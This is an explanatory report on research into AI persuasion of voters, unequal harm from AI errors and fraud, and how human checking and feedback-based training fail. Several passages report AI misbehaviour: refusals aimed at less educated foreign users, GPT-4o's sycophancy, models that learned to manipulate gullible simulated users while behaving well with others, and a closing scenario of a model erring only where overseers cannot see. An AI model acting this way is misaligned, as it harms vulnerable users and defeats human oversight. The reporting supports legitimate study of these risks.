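*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) studied voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. The researchers also tested arguments for and against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

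The table shows the gap between the average ratings of people who talked to opposing chatbots. These comparisons had no neutral control group, so a gap of 10 points means each chatbot moved people by roughly 5 points.

| Vote | Gap, ordinary instructions | Gap, AI told to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
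| Polish president, 2025 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure | 22.7 points | Not tested |

These results don't show that Americans are harder to persuade than Canadians or Poles. The gap on psychedelics was almost eight times the gap on the US presidential candidates, so the subject can matter more than the country. Many Americans already had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, while the figure for psychedelics covers only the 193 participants who didn't start with an extreme opinion. The experiments also took place at different times and used different instructions.

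Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so it isn't clear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. The warning may have put some people on guard, but people who sign up to talk politics with a chatbot may be unusually open to what it says.

### Do some groups move more than others?

In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a *Nature* referee suggests breaking the results down by age, education and ethnicity to see whether some groups are easier for AI to persuade.

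In their supplement, Lin and colleagues looked for such differences in Canada and Poland using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits participants into groups to find where the effect of the conversation differs. In Canada, trust in AI mattered most, and people with more trust changed their views more. In Poland, age mattered most, and older people changed their views less, contrary to the stereotype that they are easier to mislead.

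The search covered 19 characteristics in Canada and 18 in Poland, including education, political interest and everyday use of AI. Some characteristic will always rank first in a search like this, even if the real differences are small, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. A different characteristic ranked first in each country, so neither result has been repeated. The finding about trust is more believable, because both Yazan and colleagues and Shaw and Nave found that trusting people accept more of an AI's answers.

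The experiments with debaters and canvassers examined 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, and AI's advantage over human persuaders reliably varied with only two of them. The advantage was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, and slightly larger among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points for people with fairly low knowledge, 5.4 for people with fairly high knowledge). Because these results compare AI with human persuaders, they don't show which people are easiest for AI to persuade. For example, if AI and humans both moved young people three points further than old people, AI's advantage would be the same in both groups.

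The clearest difference is between people who already agree with the AI's position and people who don't. In the UK study of 707 issues, AI shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. This is partly because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points.

Even this difference depends on whether persuasion is measured by opinions or by actions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI about causes such as animal welfare and electoral reform, and could then sign a real petition. The persuasive conversations increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the increase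 in signatures came mainly from those who did.

The methods that changed opinions most also differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructing the chatbot to provide facts about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. A chatbot could therefore still easily mobilise a group that rarely changes its mind.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

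In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. The best evidence on what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice input and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups for the main experiment.

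For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It was to raise the idea at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when there was a natural opening. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their opinion.

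| | Hidden persuasion, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the AI's sentences naming basic income, per conversation that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in feeling that the AI was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

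The effect of hidden persuasion was so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. It was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance and which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The effect's margin of error runs from zero to 0.069. The margin for support for the monthly payment runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.7.

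People whose chatbot had hidden instructions rated it as slightly more biased than the other participants rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages.

After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, but by the end 40% had still never seen basic income mentioned.

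That explains only part of the difference between 0.034 and 0.36. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the instructions reached, roughly a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The remaining fivefold difference has other causes.

The most likely explanation is that a couple of sentences in a conversation about something else are much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. Timing may also have mattered, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation but sometimes weeks after a hidden argument. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the day before the final survey, the effect was 0.10. But these people were not a random group, so they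 may have differed in other ways.

Differences between groups were mostly too small to detect. People who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who didn't by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect seemed larger among the heaviest users of the chatbot and among people who had used AI a moderate amount before the study, which doesn't suggest that people become steadily easier or harder to persuade as they get used to AI. With an overall effect this small, even 3,160 people are too few to show who is most susceptible.

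### Exposure may matter more than susceptibility

Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the same chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to emphasise social media's benefits or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared by nine weeks. A hidden slant can influence people who discuss the subject at length, but most people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

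The results for supporters and opponents of basic income suggest that how often people hear an argument can matter more than how easily they are persuaded. In the open conversation, supporters moved more, by 0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22 for opponents. When the persuasion was hidden, opponents moved more, by 0.057 compared with 0.022 for supporters. The chatbot found fewer natural openings to argue against basic income than for it, so people who heard arguments against it encountered the subject in an average of 1.8 conversations, compared with 3.0 for those who heard arguments in favor. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference between the small hidden effects could be due to chance.

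A group that is easier to persuade could still shift less on average if fewer of its members have persuasive conversations with AI. Suppose such a conversation moves one group by 12 points and another by 8, but 5% of the first group and 20% of the second ever have one. The first group would shift by 0.6 points on average and the second by 1.6. Real groups may follow this pattern, because the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

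Exposure also matters because the effects fade. When the researchers contacted people from the debater and canvasser experiments again after five to ten months, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People may soon return to roughly their old opinion after one persuasive conversation, but not if they have one every week. This is a guess, because none of these experiments gave people repeated conversations about the same issue.

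Velez and colleagues' experiment probably overstates some risks and understates others. They chose basic income because few people have fixed opinions about it, and they paid people to keep using the chatbot. A hidden campaign on abortion or for a presidential candidate would probably have less effect. But a company could give its chatbot bolder instructions or train it specifically to persuade, though more users might notice. More people will also be exposed if asking chatbots how to vote becomes more common.

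### Changing one's mind can be an improvement

Some of an AI's arguments are right, so being open to them isn't a defect in itself. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine randomised trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is slightly more than the effect of their own open conversation about basic income. A person who could never be persuaded by a chatbot would be safe from its false arguments but would also keep any false beliefs it could have corrected.

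Readiness to change one's mind is therefore closer to response bias than to an ability to tell true from false. A person with good judgement would be persuaded more by accurate arguments than by inaccurate ones. Participants in the experiments with debaters and canvassers showed little sign of this. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with the feeling of having learned a lot.

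These are correlations, and accurate and inaccurate claims often appeared in the same conversation. A better test would randomly assign people to hear accurate or misleading arguments for the same position, then compare how much each type of argument changed people's views by age and education. If one group changed their views equally in both cases while another did so only for accurate arguments, the groups would differ in judgement, not just in openness to persuasion.

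## Do the harms fall mainly on those who catch the fewest errors?

Some groups lose more than others to AI errors and online fraud, but there is little evidence that this is because they are worse at catching errors. The best evidence for that explanation comes from an experiment in Kenya, where AI advice seems to have hurt weak businesses and helped strong ones. Elsewhere, the quality of the AI people can use and how much they stand to lose probably matter more than their ability to catch errors.

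### Detection is one of four factors

A person's expected harm from AI errors is roughly

harm = consequential uses × error rate × chance of missing an error × loss per missed error

A consequential use is one where a wrong answer could cost the person something, such as money or health. Here are invented yearly averages for the members of two groups:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential uses | 100 | 40 |
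| Error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Errors missed | 60% | 75% |
| Loss per missed error | 1 | 2 |
| Expected harm | 3 | 6 |

Group Y suffers twice as much harm, although its members use AI less than half as often. If each missed error did one unit of harm in both groups, each group would suffer three units, because Y's lower use would cancel out its higher error rate and weaker detection.

Group Y is worse than Group X at catching errors, but this explains only part of why it suffers more harm. If Y caught errors as well as X does, its harm would fall from 6 to 4.8, still well above X's 3. Halving either Y's error rate or its loss per missed error would bring its harm down to 3.

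Harm also can't differ much between groups when every group misses a lot of errors. If the best group misses 60% of errors, the worst can miss at most 100%, which would make its harm about 1.7 times as high. Shaw and Nave's first experiment suggests that people with fairly low fluid intelligence would realistically make about 1.5 times as many mistakes as people with fairly high fluid intelligence when the chatbot is wrong. Groups can differ more on AI-made portraits, where people in their 60s made three times as many mistakes as people in their 20s.

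### Errors in different languages

LLMs are less reliable on subjects and languages that seldom appear in their training data. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review several reasons for this in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. A model has few chances to learn a rare fact, and later training on more common material can overwrite it. Models also read text in chunks. A common English word is often a single chunk, while a word in a rarer language may be split into many, which makes its meaning harder to learn. When asked about something it hasn't learned, a model often gives a fluent wrong answer instead of expressing doubt.

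How much a user's language affects accuracy depends on the model. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 LLMs on 1,000 medical questions and exercises in each of nine languages, with medical experts checking the translations. The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more training data. Based on their scores, they made at most about 1.5 times as many errors in those three languages.

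The gap was much larger for some models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, got roughly 53% of answers wrong in the three languages with less data and 26% in the others. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu than in English. In Thai it was only 6 points lower, about the same gap as in Japanese and Chinese.

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They asked six models about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

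| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models that run without the internet | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One leading commercial model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The raters judged 5% of the small models' English answers harmful and 38% of their Hausa answers. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the researchers settled disagreements about what counted as harm. These percentages are rough because there were only 128 answers in total, but the difference between the small models and the commercial one is too large to dismiss.

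Some of the small models' wrong answers were fluent, but other failures would be easy to notice. One model returned nothing for most of the Hausa questions, and another sometimes replied in Swahili. People are unlikely to act on an answer they can't read, so a high error rate doesn't always mean proportionately more harm.

In some languages, the best models are almost as accurate as they are in English. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, gave four leading models of October 2025 the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. The accuracy gap ranged from 0.2 points in favour of Persian to 2.5 points in favour of English, and was not statistically significant for any model. The formulas were identical in both versions, and the models may have been able to search the web, so the gap could be larger for everyday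 questions.

The gap between languages also depends on the task. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that older models did better in English than in African languages on average, with Wolof among the weakest. But Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili and Zulu as in English. Those two languages had the largest gaps in the medical test, and medicine demands much more knowledge than sorting texts.

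Language may also affect whether people notice an error. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) warns that when a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, speakers of African languages face confidently wrong answers. Even careful users would then miss many errors if they checked only the answers that sound unsure.

### Do less educated people get worse answers?

The best-known evidence that the harms fall mainly on those who catch the fewest errors comes from Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave three LLMs multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of an imaginary user. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly as the user's education and country varied.

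| User described | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| More educated American | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| More educated Iranian | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Less educated American | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude did much worse with the biography of a less educated Iranian, but neither having less education nor being Iranian made much difference by itself. GPT-4's performance hardly changed. Llama did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so education explains little of its decline.

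Some of Claude's failures were refusals, which counted against its accuracy. Across the science questions and a second set about common misconceptions, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a user biography. A refusal leaves the user without help, sometimes in condescending language, but it doesn't give them a wrong answer that they might fail to catch.

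The biographies were also caricatures, and few people tell a chatbot about their village and their lack of schooling. This may matter, because *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) later found that the effect of a user's identity depends on how it is conveyed to the model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small models and found that stating an identity led to worse answers for some users, while writing the request in a dialect did not.

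Assistants can also learn about users from notes saved in earlier conversations. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether such notes lead assistants to leave out information a user needs, such as a carbon monoxide warning for someone asking where to put a generator. Compared with irrelevant notes, notes describing the user as anxious and not good with numbers raised the share of answers missing something critical by 3 to 12 percentage points across five models, although two of those increases could be due to chance. A saved preference for short, simple answers had a larger effect, raising the share from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If people with less schooling ask for simple answers more often, they may get worse answers, but Cahyono didn't test who asks for simple ones.

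The way people word a question has a small effect on the answer. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, put 60 low-risk medical questions to five LLMs in several versions, some with accurate medical terms and others in less technical and less structured language. Answers to the less technical versions scored 0.12 points worse on a five-point scale of how much useful information was missing. The gap between the best and worst models was far larger, at 0.79 points. Questions in Chinese got slightly fuller answers than the same questions in English. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

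Weaker English has a similar effect on writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English of varying quality, then gave a sample of the translations to 34 LLMs. Improving one aspect of a request, such as its vocabulary or organisation, by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the worst level to the best on one aspect would add at most about 0.4 points. A request that is poor in several ways would lose more, but a less polished email usually does less harm than a wrong drug dose.

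Missing information is harder to detect than a false statement, which readers can compare with what they know or look up. An answer that omits a warning may contain nothing false to check, so even careful readers will catch the omission only if they already know what the answer should have included or ask a further question.

Tests that use medical exam questions may also underestimate errors in ordinary use. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that exam questions supply all the necessary facts, while patients' questions are often short, in everyday words and missing important context. People who know little about medicine may be less likely to mention the symptom that matters, so they could get worse answers even from a model that treats every user alike. These studies found unequal answers, but none measured whether patients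 who followed the advice came to harm.

### Use is not the same as exposure

Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI tend to use it slightly more, but how often people use AI is a poor measure of how much its errors could harm them. Someone who asks for fifty jokes a month risks less than someone who asks one question about mixing medicines.

Older people's low use of AI would reduce their harm from bad advice but not from AI-made fraud. A woman who has never opened a chatbot can still get a call from a scammer using an AI imitation of her grandson's voice. For such scams, the first factor in the formula should be how many reach a person, which depends on what criminals do as well as on what the person does.

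### AI advice and small businesses in Kenya

The best test of whether poor judgement leads to measurable losses is a five-month field experiment with 640 small business owners, first described in the working paper *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. The researchers randomly chose which owners got an AI business assistant based on GPT-4, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

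The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it. Those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers attribute the difference in results to which advice the owners chose to follow. According to a review, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), stronger performers were more likely to act on advice specific to their business, while weaker performers were more likely to act on generic recommendations.

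Of the formula's terms, use and error rates seem to have been similar, while judgement differed. We would expect this pattern if unequal detection caused unequal harm. Random assignment also rules out the possibility that the weaker businesses would have declined anyway, because the study compared them with equally weak businesses that had no assistant.

The experiment still doesn't quite test detection, because generic advice can be true and useful to one business but costly for another, and failing to see that advice is unsuitable is different from failing to see that it is false. Weaker businesses may also have had less money to carry out the more specific suggestions, or less to fall back on if a change went wrong. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant, but they couldn't randomly assign good judgement. The estimates for each half of the sample are less certain than one for the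 whole sample would be. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer assistant might give less generic advice, or generic advice that is more convincing.

### Fraud losses by age

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 internet crime complaints with the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 2025 and reported losses of $7.75 billion, an average of $38,500 per complaint, according to the housing news site HousingWire. The totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* imply an average of about $16,000 for all other complaints. People in their 30s and 40s together lost $4.6 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

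Older people's losses rose 59% from 2024, when they were $4.885 billion according to Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry. HSToday reported an increase of 37%, which is also older people's share of all losses in 2025, so the two numbers may have been confused. Older people can't have become so much worse at spotting fraud in a year, but the scams may have become more convincing or more numerous.

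Savings better explain the difference in average losses. White also gives the FBI's 2024 figures for crimes involving cryptocurrency, which can be used to calculate the loss per complaint.

| Age | Complaints | Total loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 1,819 | $8 million | $4,000 |
| 20s | 13,591 | $370 million | $27,000 |
| 30s | 22,218 | $1,006 million | $45,000 |
| 40s | 22,555 | $1,462 million | $65,000 |
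| 50s | 19,317 | $1,185 million | $61,000 |
| 60 and over | 33,369 | $2,839 million | $85,000 |

Losses more than double between people's 20s and 40s, long before old age could plausibly weaken their judgement. People usually have more money to steal by their 40s. In Alberts and colleagues' experiment, older adults were also about as good as students at spotting scam emails. But recognising a scam email in a test is easier than resisting a false friend or adviser who has spent months winning someone's trust. Older people lost $3.52 billion to investment fraud in 2025, so skill with emails may not protect them from the type of fraud that causes their largest losses.

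Complaints are a particularly bad guide to who fails to notice fraud, because people must notice it before they can report it. Someone who still believes in a fake investment, for example, won't appear in the data. Some people who report fraud don't give their age, and some victims are too embarrassed to report it. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that true losses in 2025 were more than seven times those reported to the FBI.

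Most of these losses can't be attributed to AI either. In the same estimate, fraud that used AI accounts for $6.3 billion, compared with $148 billion for all online scams and crimes. Victims may not know that a scammer used AI, so the true figure could be higher. The data therefore show that fraud costs older people more, but not that they lose more to AI-made fraud because they are worse at detecting it.

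### Money, experts and the benefits of AI

Wealth, access to experts and legal protection may explain unequal harm better than the ability to catch errors does. Rich people can lose more money, but poor people may suffer more from a smaller loss. Losing $4,000 out of $5,000 in savings can be worse than losing $40,000 out of $1 million. Dollar totals like the FBI's therefore make harm look more concentrated among the wealthy than it is.

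An expert can catch an error that someone else missed before it does harm. Suppose members of group X show important AI advice to a doctor, lawyer or accountant, who catches half of the errors they missed. Their expected harm would fall from 3 to 1.5, even though they would catch no more errors themselves. If group Y can't afford such help, its expected harm would stay at 6, and the gap between the groups would grow from twofold to fourfold. Laws that make a bank or AI company repay victims would also reduce the loss from each missed error.

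The objection is convincing for fraud, where the amount people have to lose explains much of the pattern. It also fits the Hausa results, because the quality of the advice depended far more on which model people could access than on who was asking. It is weaker in Kenya, where owners with the same assistant used its advice differently, though wealth could partly explain those differences too.

People without access to experts may still gain the most from AI, because their alternative is often no advice. The formula counts only harm, so it can't show whether a group would be better off without AI. If members of group Y follow all 36 right answers they receive, they benefit overall as long as each one is worth more than about 0.17 on the scale used for losses. Members of group X get 95 right answers and suffer less harm, so each of their right answers needs to be worth only about 0.03. Right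 answers could easily be worth more than five times as much to Y if its members have nobody else to ask.

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* partly supports this. It cites several studies in which AI raised productivity most among less skilled workers and non-native speakers. That seems to contradict the Kenyan experiment, where the weaker performers did worse.

The type of work probably explains the difference. Otis and colleagues note that much of the earlier evidence came from well-defined writing tasks, where a less skilled person can often use a good draft almost as it is. Running a business is more open-ended, and owners must decide which of several plausible suggestions suits their circumstances. AI may therefore narrow the gap between more and less skilled people when it can finish a job for them, and widen it when they have to choose well among its suggestions.

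Whether people without access to experts benefit from AI also depends on which model they can use. For someone in northern Nigeria with no doctor nearby, answers as good as the commercial model's in Gabriel and colleagues' study would probably be much better than none. The small models, which are the ones that work offline, could leave the same person worse off than not asking.

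## Does uneven ability weaken the checking of AI by many people?

Uneven ability can strengthen or weaken the checking of AI by many people, depending on how their judgements are combined. It helps when one report is enough to correct an error, but hurts when a correction needs more votes than there are people who notice the error. Errors that nobody notices are a bigger problem under either rule, and both AI assistance and AI training can make them more common.

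### Ten people and one error

Suppose ten people independently see the same AI error, and each has a 30% chance of catching it. If one report is enough to correct the error, it survives only if all ten people miss it. When person i has a probability pᵢ of catching the error, the chance that at least one person catches it is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying together the terms for everyone in the group. For these ten people, that is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

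Now suppose five of them have a 60% chance of catching the error and the other five have no chance. The average is still 30%, but the group catches the error 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). The effect is smaller with two people. If each has a 30% chance, both miss the error 49% of the time. If one has a 40% chance and the other 20%, both miss it 48% of the time. For any given average, a group is most likely to miss an error when all its members are equally likely to catch it.

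Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Everyone at 30% | Five at 60%, five at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| One report is enough | 97% | 99% |
| At least six of the ten must notice | 5% | 0% |
| Each person checks their own errors | 30% | 30% |

Under the six-vote rule, the uneven group always fails because only five of its members can notice the error. But unevenness can also help a vote. If the average chance of noticing the error were 70%, an even group would reach six votes 85% of the time, while a group with five people at 100% and five at 40% would do so 92% of the time. Roughly, unevenness hurts when the average number of people who notice the error is below the number of votes required, and helps when it is above. Since most people miss a lot of AI errors, the harmful case is probably more common.

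Acting on a single report also produces false alarms. If each of the ten people flags 5% of right answers, 40% of right answers will get at least one report. Someone then has to work out which reports are correct. The six-vote rule would produce almost no false alarms but would miss nearly all the errors.

People who chat privately with an AI don't pool what they notice. The even and uneven groups both catch 30% of the AI errors they encounter, but half the people in the uneven group catch none. In this case, uneven ability affects who is harmed but not how many errors get through.

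### Errors that fool everyone

The formula works only if people miss errors independently. Suppose half of all errors are so convincing that nobody can catch them, and everyone has a 60% chance of catching each of the others. Each person still catches 30% of errors overall, but the ten together catch only about 50%, compared with 97% before. Adding more people wouldn't help catch the convincing errors.

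Testing people one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem, because each person would score 30% in both cases.

Pooling also fails when skilled people never see the errors that others miss. For example, only people who read Hausa can check an AI's answers in Hausa. If the five skilled people and the five who catch nothing see different errors, the ten together catch 99% of the errors that the skilled people see and none of the errors that the others see. Differences between countries or age groups therefore matter more when the groups use AI in different languages or for different purposes.

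### Do people miss the same errors?

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people who do paid AI tasks online. The 3,957 questions resembled the work of checking an AI. Some asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, while others tested knowledge of facts and cultures. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

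The table compares individuals with committees on four types of question, using the items that the researchers set aside for testing.

| Type of question | One person | Committee of three |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 71% | 80% |
| Cultural knowledge | 60% | 71% |
| Safety of household tasks | 83% | 85% |
| Deceptive messages | 46% | 47% |

Committees did much better than individuals on facts and cultural knowledge, probably because people who were wrong often gave different wrong answers. Committees gained little on household tasks, where the only choices were to carry out the task or refuse it. A committee of three was right 85% of the time on these tasks, but would have been right about 92% of the time if people had made their mistakes independently. People therefore tended to misjudge the same tasks, though only 11 people did this part of the study without AI help. Voting could hardly help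 with deceptive messages, because individuals were right less than half the time.

People and AI systems often got different questions wrong. Across all questions, unaided committees were right 62.5% of the time and the LLM Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%.

On seven of the eight sets of questions, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than another LLM, Gemini, even though Gemini was more accurate overall than the committees. A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking. This is a reason not to exclude people from oversight just because they score poorly on average.

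Some of the corrections came from response bias, because people were more cautious than Sonnet. For one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one safe task that people accepted.

### AI help can create shared blind spots

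Shi and colleagues also tested two ways for AI to help the people who check it. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it had given most consistently. The table shows how often the committees were right.

| Type of help | AI wrong, no help | AI wrong, with help | All questions, no help | All questions, with help |
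|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suggested answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

With help, the committees corrected 40% to 44% fewer of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy barely changed despite this loss because they also did better on questions that the AI got right, by 7.3 points with suggested answers and 11.5 points with smaller questions.

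In one question, a user asked which statement matched "my demographic trend" for eating disorders. The AI chose an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working unaided correctly called this deceptive. When people were shown suggested answers, two of three said it wasn't deceptive, so the committee got it wrong.

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose one of the suggestions rarely picked the right one. They did so 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% of the time when judging which of two AI replies a user had preferred.

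Individuals showed the same pattern as committees. When the AI was wrong, they were 11 to 13 points less accurate with its help than without it, averaged across the eight sets of questions. The researchers don't break their results down by age, education or country, so the study can't show whether some groups lost more accuracy than others.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026 and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The label "AI wrong" is based on an answer the AI gave alone, which didn't always match the help people saw. On some factual questions, for example, the AI could search the web when answering alone but not when helping.

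The main result is still believable because randomised experiments have found similar effects. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, wrong advice from a chatbot made people less accurate than they would have been alone. If everyone on a committee gets help from the same AI, they can all repeat its errors, and the committee loses much of the benefit of having several members.

Even when someone is right, people still need to know whom to believe. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and an unaided committee would have given 78.0% accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried to automate the choice between the two sources, testing 260 combinations of AI systems, types of help and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below always using the better source.

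### When people's ratings train the AI

People also check AI by rating its answers. Companies use ratings from users and paid raters to train LLMs to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If people rate an error highly, training can spread it to everyone who uses the model.

Training on user ratings works more like taking an average than acting on a single report. Suppose 30% of users notice an error in a flattering answer and give it a thumbs-down, while everyone else gives it a thumbs-up. If only 60% of users like a blunt but correct answer, training will favour the wrong answer by 70% to 60%. The averages would be the same whether every user had a 30% chance of noticing the error or half had a 60% chance and the others none.

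OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where user approval was a poor guide. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

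Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

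The expert testers were in the same position as the five skilled people under the six-vote rule. But their warning was also vague. They worried about the model's tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. A clearer warning might have had more influence.

Two studies suggest that the problem extends beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that sycophancy made users trust the models more. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. The AI most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought. Severe cases were rare, at fewer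 than one conversation in 1,000, but users who approve of such answers mislead the company about their quality.

### Who is harmed by bad feedback?

Training on user feedback could harm everyone or only the people who reward bad answers. Which happens seems to depend on whether the model can tell users apart.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, the users told a chatbot therapist about harmful desires, such as taking drugs. Most users rated responsible advice higher, but a small group, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement higher. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else suitable advice.

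Differences between users would directly weaken oversight if a model could recognise who misses errors. It could then make errors only with the five people in our group who never notice them. The five skilled people would never see those errors, so the chance of a report would fall from 99% to zero.

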